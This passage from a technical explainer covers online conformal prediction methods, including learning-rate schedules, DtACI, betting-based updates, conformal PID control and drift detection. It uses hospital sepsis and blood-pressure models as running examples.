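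An event that happens "infinitely often" can still be extremely rare. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is at its correct value of 0.9. Coverage falls straight to zero only if 180 outcomes in a row are covered while the prediction sets keep shrinking, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^85.

Ordinary fluctuation is the more practical problem. For these scores, each step adds a variance of about 0.09η² to the threshold, while the average pull towards 0.9 removes a fraction 2η of the existing variance. The variance therefore settles at 0.045η. With η = 0.05, instantaneous coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, which does not shrink over time. Full coverage is only about two standard deviations above the 0.9 target.

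Other online learning methods can also balance their errors without making good individual decisions. In an experiment in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.2 estimated the mean of independent, normally distributed data. The average error went to zero, but the average loss stayed above that of the best fixed estimate because the estimate kept moving back and forth across the mean.

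### Constant and decaying rates on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant learning rate of 0.05 with a decaying rate of t^(−0.6), at a 90% coverage target. The decaying rate starts at 1 and falls below 0.05 after about 150 outcomes. They used a fixed threshold as a benchmark, chosen in hindsight to cover 90% of the sequence.

One dataset, Elec2, has 45,312 readings of electricity demand in New South Wales, Australia, and drifts considerably. The forecast for each reading was the average demand from 24 to 48 hours earlier, and the score was the absolute error. Instantaneous coverage can't be estimated from a single outcome, so the experiment ran on every second reading and used the others to estimate it. The other dataset was the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These images are shuffled, so their distribution doesn't drift.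 The experiment ran on 45,000 of them and used the other 5,000 to estimate coverage.

On both datasets, instantaneous coverage swung widely with the constant learning rate and stayed close to 90% with the decaying one. Long-run coverage quickly approached 90% with both rates, so they looked the same by that measure.

The constant rate seemed better when judged by rolling coverage, which it kept closer to 90% over a moving window of 1,000 outcomes. Rolling coverage fluctuated more with the decaying rate, though no more than with the benchmark. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the constant rate's steadier coverage to overcorrection. After a chance run of misses, the constant-rate tracker produces sets that are much too wide, which guarantee coverage for a while and bring the window's average back to 90%.

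For the evenly spread scores, coverage over 1,000 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.95 points when the correct threshold is held fixed. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, the coverage error over the same window equals the change in the threshold divided by 0.05 × 1,000, and its standard deviation is only about 0.13 points. Rolling coverage therefore varies about one-seventh as much as it does with the correct threshold, even though instantaneous coverage is off by several points at a typical step. A hospital that chose between the two by how steady rolling coverage looked would wrongly pick the constant learning rate.

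However, Elec2 is a fairly easy test of the decaying rate. The forecast follows demand from day to day, so much of the drift in demand probably cancels out of the scores.

### Recovery after a sudden shift

A decaying learning rate makes the threshold slow to adapt to a late shift in the scores, a problem that does not arise with stable data. Suppose the threshold starts at 0, every nonconformity score is 0 for the first 10,000 outcomes, and every later score is 1. The threshold stays near 0 until the jump. Every outcome after the jump is then a miss until the threshold reaches 1, and with α = 0.1 each miss raises it by 0.9η_t.

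At a constant rate of 0.05, recovery again takes about 23 misses. The rate t^(−0.6) has dropped to 0.004 by the time of the jump, so recovery takes about 280 misses. The rate 1/t has dropped to 0.0001 and keeps shrinking during recovery. After n misses at this rate, the threshold has risen by about 0.9 × ln((10,000 + n)/10,000), so it takes about 20,000 misses to rise by 1.

| Learning rate | Misses before recovery | Error rate since the start, at recovery | Outcomes needed after a jump from 1 to 0 |
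|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0.05 | 23 | 10.2% | 200 |
| t^(−0.6) | 280 | 12.5% | 2,700 |
| 1/t | 20,000 | 70% | 220 million |

On a 20-bed ward with hourly prediction windows, the recoveries in the second column would take about one hour, 14 hours and six weeks if every outcome were known immediately.

The last column is for a threshold of 1 when the scores drop to 0. The sets then cover every outcome but are far too large, and they shrink slowly because each covered outcome lowers the threshold by only 0.1η_t.

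The example also shows that the 1/t rate itself causes the failure, so a better proof would not fix it. After a jump, recovery takes about twice as long as the entire record before it, because it depends on the ratio of outcomes after the jump to outcomes before it. A jump after a million outcomes therefore causes about two million misses. An opponent who repeats the jump each time the threshold settles can push the overall error rate to around 70% each time, so long-run coverage never converges.

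A simple compromise is to let the rate decay to a floor, say 0.01. Long-run coverage is still guaranteed because η_T T keeps growing, and the largest possible jump causes at most about 110 misses. The threshold doesn't converge, but for evenly spread scores its coverage fluctuates by only about two percentage points.

Gradual drift has a similar effect. If the right threshold rises by v per step, the tracker keeps up only if its average update is also v, which requires an error rate of α + v/η. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, simulated a model whose bias grows by 0.002 per step for 10,000 steps. For that drift and a 10% target, the formula gives an error rate of 30% at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and 12% at 0.1. With a learning rate of t^(−0.6), the tracker would be missing about 60% of outcomes by the end.

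Liang and colleagues tested learning rates in this setting and three others: noise that jumps twice, noise that grows smoothly, and no drift. They compared constant rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 with two decaying rates by summing the errors in instantaneous coverage, and found that the best rate differed between settings. Large constant rates reacted quickly but fluctuated even on stable data. Small and decaying rates were steadier but lagged, most visibly after the jumps in noise.

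### Resetting the rate

Another way to get quick recovery and stability is to let the rate decay while the data look stable and reset it to a higher value when they seem to have shifted. The theorem for arbitrary rates covers this. Since 1/η_t rises between resets and drops at each one, the absolute values of its increments sum to at most (2N + 1)/η_min, where N is the number of resets and η_min is the smallest rate. (Angelopoulos and colleagues print 2N instead of 2N + 1, which would make the bound zero for a rate that never increases.) Long-run coverage still holds if resets become rare relative to T and the rate doesn't get too small between them.

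Each reset of the learning rate weakens the worst-case guarantee. With a learning rate of t^(−0.6) on sepsis scores, the bound on coverage error after 20,000 outcomes is 3.8 percentage points. Restarting the schedule once, at the halfway point, raises the bound to 7.5 points.

In an appendix, Angelopoulos and colleagues test a version that resets the decaying learning rate after 10 misses in a row or 30 covered outcomes in a row. After a reset, the rate is the size of the recent scores divided by k^0.6, where k is the number of steps since the reset. When the scores jump from 0 to 1, the first 10 misses trigger a reset and the next two raise the threshold above 1. Recovery therefore takes 12 misses, compared with 280 for the plain decaying rate.

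The comparison used more than 3,000 time series from M4, a large and varied collection. It included DtACI, a version of adaptive conformal inference that tunes its own learning rate. The error column gives the squared error of the threshold relative to the variance of the scores.

| Method | Coverage | Squared error | Share of infinite sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 90.2% | 2.9 | 1.1% |
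| Decaying rate | 90.0% | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| Decaying rate with resets | 88.5% | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 5.4 | 3.7% |

Resets gave the most accurate threshold but lowered coverage by 1.5 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that 30 covered outcomes in a row trigger a reset. At 90% coverage, ten misses in a row almost never happen by chance, but 30 covered outcomes in a row happen about once every 226 outcomes, so the method keeps resetting even on stable data. After each false alarm, the next covered outcomes lower the threshold sharply. The theorem also requires resets to become rare, so it no longer guarantees the long-run coverage target when they continue at a steady rate.

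Liang and colleagues use a proper statistical test in their method, DriftOCP. It does without a learning rate and works as follows:

1. Hold the threshold fixed for a round of outcomes. Rounds last 3 steps, then 9, then 27, and so on.
2. After each outcome, look at every stretch of the current round that ends now. Take the difference between the number of covered outcomes and the expected number, and divide it by the square root of the stretch's length.
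3. If the result exceeds a limit for any stretch, declare a shift and start again with a round of 3.
4. If a round ends without an alarm, set the next threshold to the appropriate quantile of that round's scores.

The test uses the square root because differences due to chance grow at that rate. In the experiments the limit was 4, so an alarm takes 20 outcomes if all are misses but about 1,600 if all are covered. The test is therefore much slower to detect that sets have become too wide. The limit in the theorem is much higher, about 78 for a round that starts near step 10,000. Even an unbroken run of misses would need about 7,500 outcomes to exceed it.

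With the theorem's limit, the total error in instantaneous coverage grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, when the distribution changes abruptly N times. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can guarantee a slower rate. In the simulations, DriftOCP did about as well as the best learning rate for each setting, without advance information about the setting. However, the theory assumes independent outcomes, and outcomes in successive hours of one patient's stay are not independent. DriftOCP also has no guarantee of long-run coverage on arbitrary sequences.

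### What a strict long-run guarantee costs

A method with such a guarantee must perform worse on stable data, and in November 2026 Gui and colleagues worked out how much worse. They describe the strictness of the guarantee by a number β between 0 and 1. For every T, the number of misses after T outcomes may differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant. At β = 1 the permitted difference never grows, as with a constant learning rate. A learning rate that decays as t^(−(1−β)) satisfies the guarantee for the same β, so t^(−0.6) corresponds to β = 0.4.

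Gui and colleagues study the total error in instantaneous coverage over T steps of independent, identically distributed data. They prove that the smallest total error any method can guarantee grows like √T when β is at most 1/2, and like T^β when β is larger. A stricter guarantee, meaning a larger β, therefore raises the growth rate only above β = 1/2, a change they call a phase transition.

The √T part comes from learning the threshold. A threshold estimated from t past scores has a coverage error of around 1/√t, and these errors add up to about √T, with or without a long-run guarantee.

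The T^β part comes from enforcing the limit. Even with a perfect threshold, the number of misses after 10,000 outcomes has a standard deviation of 30. Under the guarantee with κ = 0.5, that number can differ from its target by at most 315 at β = 0.3, 50 at β = 0.5 and 8 at β = 0.7. At β = 0.7, even a method that knew the true distribution would have to repeatedly output wrong sets on purpose to stay within the limit.

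Counting these interventions gives the exponent. Chance differences reach the limit, T^(1−β), within about T^(2−2β) outcomes. A sequence of length T contains about T^(2β−1) stretches of that length, and each one forces about T^(1−β) departures from the ideal sets, so the total number of departures is about T^β.

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the lowest possible growth rate. Truncated split conformal prediction uses the ordinary split conformal set, computed from all past scores, except in two situations:

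- If one more miss would take the count above its upper limit, the set contains every possible outcome.
- If one more covered outcome would take the count below its lower limit, the set is empty.

With β = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the method intervenes around the 10,000th outcome only if the number of misses differs from its target of 1,000 by about 50 or more.

Quantile tracking with a decaying learning rate η_t has a higher total loss than truncation because it moves the threshold after every outcome, while truncation intervenes only when the count is at its limit. The tracker's threshold fluctuates around the right value by an amount proportional to √η_t, and its total loss grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than optimal for every β between 0 and 1.

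Gui and colleagues confirmed these rates in simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 steps and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Truncation at β = 0.3 added almost no error to that of split conformal prediction. Under the same long-run guarantee, the tracker accumulated error faster at all three strictness levels tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), even though it started at the correct threshold.

The gap is smaller in practice than the exponents suggest, and few hospitals would notice it. By a rough calculation for evenly spread scores, the average error in instantaneous coverage over 250,000 steps is about 0.6 percentage points for a tracker with learning rate t^(−0.6) and 0.1 for split conformal prediction.

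The optimality result does not cover drift. When the scores jump from 0 to 1, split conformal prediction keeps its threshold near 0 until a tenth of all scores are 1, which takes about 1,100 outcomes. If the count of misses was on target before the jump, truncation with β = 0.5 and κ = 0.5 allows about 55 misses in a row. After that, most sets contain every possible outcome until the threshold catches up. The long-run guarantee holds throughout, but the sets are useless for about 1,000 outcomes. Gui and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep sets informative under drift while enforcing such a guarantee.

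### Rules of thumb

None of these theorems gives a number to use, and in practice researchers rely on a few defaults.

The usual reference point for the learning rate in adaptive conformal inference is γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès chose by looking at results. It kept the error level fairly steady but was large enough to follow the shifts in their data. Larger values also protected against those shifts, while very small ones behaved much like a fixed level. Zinflou uses 0.01 for electricity records.

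Gibbs and Candès support the choice with a theorem about data whose distribution depends on a hidden state that changes at random. The theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared error in instantaneous coverage. One term in the limit grows as γ shrinks, because the method lags, and another grows with γ, because the level fluctuates. The best compromise is γ = √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the ideal error level, so the rate should double if drift is four times as fast. By this formula, 0.005 is right if the ideal level moves by 0.0000125 per step. But nobody knows d in advance, and Gibbs and Candès say the formula isn't directly usable.

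A default learning rate chosen for share prices also may not suit a hospital, because the rate applies per outcome, not per day. In the ideal case, where past scores have the same distribution as new ones, γ = 0.005 halves an error in the level after about 139 outcomes. That takes more than six months with daily share prices, but about seven hours on a ward with 480 prediction windows a day.

In the PID paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a learning rate for quantile tracking of one tenth of the largest score in a recent window. Their window is as long as the initial stretch of data used to train the forecasting model. This recommendation is again based on experience. They report that the rule usually gives good results, that much higher rates make the sets volatile, and that much lower ones may not keep up. Scaling by the scores gives the rate the same units as the threshold, such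 as mmHg. If the largest recent error is 30 mmHg, the rate is 3 mmHg, so a miss raises the threshold by 2.7 mmHg and a covered outcome lowers it by 0.3 mmHg. For sepsis scores with a recent maximum near 1, the rate is about 0.1.

The rule protects less against data errors than a constant rate does. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 120 as 1,200 and the prediction was 110, the score is 1,090 and the rate becomes 109. That miss raises the threshold by 98 mmHg, and every further miss does the same until the mistyped value leaves the window. A hospital that uses this rule should discard impossible values first, or use a high quantile of recent scores instead of the maximum.

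*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a variant that scales the rate by the difference between the largest and smallest recent scores. If all recent scores lie between 40 and 50, a tenth of the maximum is 5, while a tenth of the range is 1. The smaller rate fits better when the threshold only has to move within that range. Scaling is still standard in newer work. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) multiplies its rate by the recent size of the scores, and combines several controllers with different settings to avoid depending on any one of them.

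Another option is to tune the rate in simulations. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) does this by choosing a separate constant rate for each kind of shift and each delay before outcomes arrive, using a criterion that weighs coverage against interval width. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but to choose a rate this way, a hospital would have to know which kind of shift was coming.

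## How can the method adapt when the speed of drift is unknown?

A hospital can't choose the best learning rate in advance, because it doesn't know how fast its data will drift, and the speed can change from one month to the next. It can instead run the method with several learning rates at once and favour whichever has done best recently. Other methods use no learning rate, or base the update on more than whether the last prediction set missed the true outcome.

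### Several learning rates at once

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies of adaptive conformal inference in parallel, with learning rates that double from 0.001 to 0.128. Each copy keeps its own error level, and the prediction set uses a weighted average of the eight levels. After each outcome, this method, called dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), updates the weights as follows.

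1. Find the level at which the set would only just have contained the outcome.
2. Compute each copy's quantile loss, which measures how far its own level was from that value.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−2.8 × loss). The constant 2.8 is for a 10% target and comes from a formula in the paper.
4. Take 0.1% of the total weight and share it equally among the eight copies.

Suppose a level of 0.02 would only just have covered the outcome. A slow copy still at 0.1 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and a fast copy already at 0.03 has a loss of 0.009. Their weights are multiplied by 0.82 and 0.98. If the two start with equal weights and their levels don't change, after ten such outcomes the slow copy has about 18% of the fast copy's weight. Step 4 keeps every copy's weight high enough to recover when conditions change.

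An earlier method, AgACI (Zaffran and colleagues, 2022), also combines several learning rates but gives old and new losses equal weight. Gibbs and Candès compared the two methods on simulated data in which the jumps in the mean were small, then large, then small again. AgACI was slow to raise its average learning rate when the large jumps began, and it never lowered the rate afterwards. On stable data AgACI was slightly more accurate, because DtACI's learning rate can't shrink to zero.

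In the share price experiment, adaptive conformal inference had struggled when the score was the plain error. DtACI kept coverage close to 90% with both scores, using the same settings. Gibbs and Candès also grouped the trading days by the error level in use and found coverage near 90% in most groups. If DtACI had only been making up for past misses with oversized sets, coverage would have been too high at low error levels and too low at high ones.

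Averaging weakens the long-run guarantee, because the telescoping proof works for one copy and its own misses, while the user sees a set built from the average of eight levels. Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate still converges to the target if the constant in step 3 and the share in step 4 both shrink to zero over time. Shrinking them would make the weights depend more and more on old data, so they recommend keeping both fixed. The error rate can then settle slightly off target, though the difference was too small to matter in their examples.

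Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) went further with strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP). It keeps starting new trackers, most of which run only briefly, so some of them use only recent data. Its main guarantee is a bound on regret.

### Why low regret is not enough

Regret here is the total quantile loss of the thresholds used, minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. It is low if the average difference tends to zero. SAOCP keeps regret low on every stretch of a given length, so good thresholds in calm months can't make up for poor ones in a bad week.

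Low regret does not guarantee correct coverage, because coverage depends only on which side of the score the threshold is on, while the loss also depends on the distance between them. Suppose every outcome has a score of 0.5 and the threshold at step t is 0.5 + 1/√t. The best fixed threshold, 0.5, has no loss. Over 10,000 outcomes the regret is about 20, or 0.002 per outcome, and this average keeps falling. Yet every set covers its outcome, so coverage is 100% when the target is 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses this example. With a threshold of 0.5 − 1/√t, the regret is about 0.018 per outcome and also tends to zero, but every set misses its outcome.

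Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret does not guarantee useful coverage on arbitrary sequences. It does guarantee coverage when outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold ignores the patient's features, and the scores are spread out, unlike those in the example. Low swap regret is a stricter condition that requires low regret separately on the steps that used each threshold value. Under a mild smoothness condition, it is equivalent to having the right coverage at each of those values, even on arbitrary sequences.

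Liu and colleagues use another strict measure, linearized regret. It replaces each loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the current threshold, so it equals the sum of slope × (current threshold − comparison threshold). In the first example, the slope is always 0.1. Against a comparison threshold of 0.4, every step adds more than 0.01, so the total grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, T. More generally, the slopes add up to αT minus the number of misses. If coverage is persistently wrong, this sum grows in proportion to T, and so does the linearized regret against some comparison threshold. Coverage must therefore approach the target if linearized regret is low against every comparison threshold.

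Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, state that SAOCP has its own coverage guarantee, with an expected error rate that approaches the target under some regularity conditions. Liu and colleagues object that SAOCP requires the user to specify the largest possible score. This maximum is 1 for sepsis scores, but the user has to guess it for blood pressure errors.

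### Betting in place of a learning rate

Podkopaev and colleagues (2024) removed the learning rate by turning the problem into a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it before each outcome, and the method uses the stake as the threshold. With a 10% target, each unit staked gains 0.9 if the set misses and loses 0.1 if it covers. The game is fair if exactly one outcome in ten is a miss. If misses are too common, the gambler's wealth and the threshold grow exponentially until the misses stop.

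The standard Krichevsky-Trofimov rule sets the fraction of wealth to stake. At step t, this fraction is the sum of past gains and losses per unit staked, divided by t. Suppose blood pressure errors are all 48 mmHg and the gambler's unit is 1 mmHg. The first threshold is 0, so the first outcome is a miss, and the next threshold is 0.45. After five misses the threshold is 4.3, after nine it is 39, and after ten it is 68. Two covered outcomes then bring it down to just under 48. Quantile tracking with a learning rate of 1 mmHg would need 54 misses to get from 0 to 48.

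The threshold moves more slowly as the record grows, because the fraction is an average over the whole record. By a rough calculation, doubling the threshold after 10,000 stable outcomes takes about 40 misses in a row. The method has no learning rate to set, but this slowdown is much like that of a decaying learning rate.

Podkopaev and colleagues showed that coverage converges to the target, and Liu and colleagues added a bound for finite T. The table compares their bound with the one for quantile tracking at a constant rate of 0.05.

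| Largest score | Outcomes | Betting | Quantile tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sepsis) | 1,000 | 15 points | 2.1 points |
| 1 (sepsis) | 10,000 | 5.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 200 mmHg (blood pressure) | 10,000 | 6.4 points | 40 points |

Betting's guarantee is looser than that of a well-chosen learning rate but much tighter than that of a badly chosen one. The guarantee depends on the size of the scores only through a logarithm, so their size hardly affects it. Scores may even grow over time as a power of t.

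Liu and colleagues argue that this rule wastes an opportunity because it treats bets in the two directions alike, although misses and covered outcomes have very different payoffs. They describe the game as a market with two imaginary stocks. At a 10% target miss rate, one stock grows tenfold after a miss, the other gains 11% after a covered outcome, and each becomes worthless otherwise. Their method, UP-OCP, divides the money between the stocks using Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which averages over every fixed split and gives more weight to splits that would have earned more so far. In their experiments on real and simulated data, it balanced set size and coverage better than the earlier online methods they tried. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to coverage within separate groups.

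### Conformal PID control

Engineers have long used proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted the idea to prediction sets, with the error rate as the quantity to hold. The threshold is the sum of three parts:

- Quantile tracking, which responds to the latest outcome.
- An integral term, which depends on how far the total number of misses is from its target.
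- A forecast of the next score, from a second model that they call a scorecaster.

The suggested integral term is K × tan(x log t / (Ct)), where x is the number of misses above target and K and C are constants. The term grows slowly at first as x rises, then very steeply. For example, with K = 10 mmHg, C = 0.2 and t = 1,000, it adds 3.6 mmHg when x is 10, 17 mmHg when x is 30, and about 600 mmHg when x is 45. When x is 46 or more, the term is infinite, so the next set contains every possible outcome and x must fall.

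This is why the long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster and for scores of any size. With the tangent formula, however, the limit on x grows almost as fast as t, so the guaranteed margin shrinks slowly. For C = 0.2, it is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and still 2.3 points after a million. The method also has more constants to choose than quantile tracking, though their exact values may not matter much. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* tested 343 combinations of constants on one simulated series, and all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%. The best combination in hindsight gave intervals only about 3% narrower than those from the recommended settings.

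The scorecaster can anticipate a shift, whereas feedback responds only after misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. The forecasts came from the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble predicted too few deaths, and its 80% intervals missed 8 times in 10 weeks. With conformal PID control, the intervals missed 3 times in the same 10 weeks, which is 70% coverage. Intervals with true 80% coverage would miss three or more times in about a third of such stretches by chance, so this result is consistent with the 80% target.

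Much of the improvement probably came from extra data, though. The scorecaster used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, while most models in the ensemble ignored the connections between states. When other states' forecasts turned out too low, it could raise California's intervals early. The paper reports similar improvements for other states, such as New York and Texas. A hospital could expect a similar improvement only if it had a signal its risk model lacked, such as the week's influenza admissions. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a scorecaster with little or no signal adds noise, which can make the sets larger and coverage less stable.

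### Using the size of the errors

Quantile tracking makes the same correction for a near miss as for a huge one. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* changes this by smoothing the quantile loss. If x is the score minus the threshold, the ordinary loss is (err_t − α)x, and err_t jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero. Replacing that jump with a smooth S-shaped curve f(x) adds a term to the gradient, and one version of the update is

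q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α + x f′(x))

The function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) suits scores between 0 and 1. With it, a miss by 0.01 raises the threshold by about 0.92η, and a miss by 0.15 raises it by 1.12η. A miss by 0.8 gets almost no extra correction because the curve is flat there, so a mistyped value still can't move the threshold far. The change is proportionally larger for covered outcomes. A score 0.15 below the threshold lowers it by 0.32η, compared with 0.1η under the basic update, so oversized sets can shrink about three times as fast.

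However, the extra terms also enter the telescoping sum, so the error rate settles at α minus their average. Most of the terms are negative because most outcomes are covered. With evenly spread scores, a 10% target and a small learning rate, the error rate would settle at about 15%. Making the curve ten times steeper removes nearly all of this bias, but then the extra term matters only for scores within about 0.05 of the threshold.

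Another option is to model how each error depends on earlier ones. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) note in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* that Areces and colleagues (2025) derive their update from an explicit online optimization problem. The simplest model of this kind sets the threshold to a + b × (last error). With a = 14 mmHg and b = 0.5, the threshold is 19 mmHg after an error of 10 and 34 mmHg after an error of 40, so it rises immediately after a bad prediction. Gradient descent on the quantile loss adjusts both coefficients, adding η(err_t − α) to a and that amount times the last error to b.

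The sum for *a* telescopes as before, so the error rate converges to the target if *a* grows more slowly than *T*. If *b* also grows more slowly than *T*, misses can't remain more common after large errors than after small ones. For scores and inputs between 0 and 1, Ramalingam and colleagues prove that such coefficients grow no faster than √*T*, so the coverage error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. The bound for a single threshold shrinks like 1/*T*, so the more flexible model has a weaker worst-case guarantee. It is only worth using if past errors help to predict the next one.

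### Drift detection when the drift is gradual

Liang and colleagues designed DriftOCP for both gradual drift and sudden jumps. It recalibrates after a statistical test detects a shift. They measure gradual drift by adding up, over time, the largest gap between each step's distribution of scores and the next step's. DriftOCP's total error in instantaneous coverage is then within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

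A rough calculation gives the best achievable error. At a 90% target, a threshold estimated from the last w scores has a random coverage error of about 0.24/√w. If drift changes the coverage of a fixed threshold by v per step, using old scores adds an error of about wv/2. For v = 0.0001, the sum is smallest with about 180 scores, where the typical coverage error is 2.7 percentage points. This minimum error grows with the cube root of v, so drift eight times as fast would double it. Over T steps with total drift V, the errors add up to the order of V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

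These results require independent outcomes. On a ward, one patient whom the model misjudges for 20 straight hours could produce enough misses to trigger the test, even though nothing at the hospital has changed. DriftOCP would then discard good calibration data. Liang and colleagues also have a version for models that keep retraining on incoming data. It requires a stable training method, meaning a small change in the data changes the fitted model only slightly.

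Sometimes a hospital knows the date of a shift, for example when it replaces its laboratory equipment. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) points out that the earlier methods, including DtACI, SAOCP and conformal PID control, give no error rate for a known number of outcomes after an announced change.

### The methods on the same data

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* compared several of these methods in October 2026. Its simulations used 6,000 normally distributed observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that stayed constant, drifted gradually or jumped. The paper's own method, PID-Expert, averages the thresholds of 343 PID controllers and gives more weight to those with narrow intervals and few misses. At a 90% target, every method in the table had overall coverage between 89.7% and 90.6%. Each cell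 gives the mean interval width followed by the lowest coverage in any window of 500 outcomes, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Constant mean | Gradual drift | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 3.30 / 87.8% | 5.80 / 87.0% | 4.53 / 86.1% |
| AgACI | 3.30 / 87.5% | 5.69 / 87.0% | 4.44 / 84.8% |
| Conformal PID | 3.41 / 89.2% | 5.08 / 88.8% | 4.26 / 88.8% |
| PID-Expert | 3.34 / 88.6% | 4.98 / 87.3% | 4.17 / 87.3% |

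On stable data the ideal width is 3.29, and DtACI and AgACI come close to it. Under drift, both PID methods have narrower intervals and smaller dips in coverage than those two. In the jump setting, the mean changed by small amounts in the first and last thirds of the data and by large amounts in the middle third. Coverage fell temporarily with every method when the large changes began. After they ended, DtACI and AgACI took longer than the PID methods to narrow their intervals again. Coverage was averaged over windows of 500 outcomes, so the results can't show how far it fell in the first hours after a shift.

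The ranking changed on real data. For hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, with a neural network as the forecaster, DtACI's intervals had an average width of 334 rides, compared with 355 for conformal PID and 332 for PID-Expert. Coverage was 89.4%, 89.9% and 90.0%, respectively. Adaptation brought no visible benefit in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026), which used more than 3,000 series of monthly sales and forecast up to 12 months ahead. Adaptive conformal inference reached 90% coverage, but split conformal prediction with a rolling calibration set did better on a score that combines width and misses.

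Neither comparison includes SAOCP. Jun and Ohn tested it on 1,000 simulated observations in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed abruptly after the 250th. Normally the calibration set keeps each error as it was when the prediction was made, but Jun and Ohn's own method recomputes all the recent errors with the latest model, leaving out each point in turn. The table shows coverage and mean width averaged over 50 runs, all with kernel ridge regression as the forecasting model. Scale-free gradient descent, also from Bhatnagar and colleagues, divides each step by the combined size of past gradients.

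| Update | Old errors kept | Errors recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 95.5% / 4.13 | 90.5% / 2.89 |
| AgACI | 95.2% / 4.16 | 90.5% / 2.94 |
| DtACI | 95.2% / 4.16 | 90.4% / 2.92 |
| SAOCP | 94.5% / 3.87 | 91.3% / 3.04 |
| Scale-free gradient descent | 94.6% / 3.76 | 90.2% / 2.72 |

When the old errors were kept, every method's coverage was above target, probably because the model made large errors just after the shift and these stayed in the calibration set after the model had learned the new relation. SAOCP's intervals were about 0.3 narrower than DtACI's, while recomputing the errors narrowed the intervals by 0.8 to 1.2. For a risk model that retrains regularly, out-of-date errors may therefore do more harm than a poor learning rate. Recomputing is only practical for models with a shortcut formula for leave-one-out errors, such as kernel ridge regression. With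 most others, a hospital would have to refit the model once for every point in the calibration set.

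## What does coverage mean when the outcome is sepsis or no sepsis?

A sepsis model has only two candidate answers, so its prediction set can't widen or narrow gradually as a blood pressure interval can. For a patient with risk score p, "sepsis" has a nonconformity score of 1 − p and "no sepsis" has a score of p. With a threshold of q, the prediction set includes "sepsis" when p is at least 1 − q and "no sepsis" when p is at most q.

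### The four possible sets

These two rules allow four sets. The table shows which risk scores lead to each of them at a high and a low threshold.

| Threshold q | "No sepsis" only | Both | Neither | "Sepsis" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | never | above 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | never | between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 or more |

At a threshold of 0.5 or more, some prediction sets contain both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", and none are empty. Below 0.5, some sets are empty and none contain both. The sets with both answers or neither go to patients with mid-range risk scores.

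At the bedside, a prediction set containing only "sepsis" is closest to an ordinary alarm, and one containing only "no sepsis" means no alarm. A set containing both means the model can't exclude either at the chosen error rate, so a clinician might examine the patient or repeat a lactate test. An empty set always fails to cover the true outcome, because one of the two answers must be true.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, propose that the system act when the prediction set has a single answer and pass the case to a human when it has both answers or neither. With this nonconformity score, an empty set only shows that the risk score is near the middle, though they take it as a sign of an atypical patient. A patient unlike anyone in the training data could still get a risk score of 0.01 and a confident "no sepsis".

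### How 95% coverage can miss every septic patient

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 prediction windows, of which 200 are septic. A 95% coverage target allows 500 misses, so the method can miss all 200 septic windows and still meet the target. Predicting "no sepsis" for every window would give 98% coverage.

A septic share of 2% is realistic. *Self-attention with temporal prior* describes the sepsis data from the PhysioNet Challenge 2019, which have 1,424,171 hourly rows from 40,336 intensive care patients, 2,932 of them septic. If each septic patient had 12 septic rows, about 2.5% of all rows would be septic.

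Quantile tracking can easily end up in this situation. When sepsis is rare, a model may give every window a risk score below 0.5. Every septic window then has a nonconformity score above 0.5, and every non-septic window has one below 0.5. To reach 500 misses, the threshold has to fall until the sets miss all 200 septic windows and the 300 non-septic windows with the highest risk scores. No set ever contains "sepsis". The windows with the highest risk scores get empty sets, and the rest, including any septic ones, get "no sepsis".

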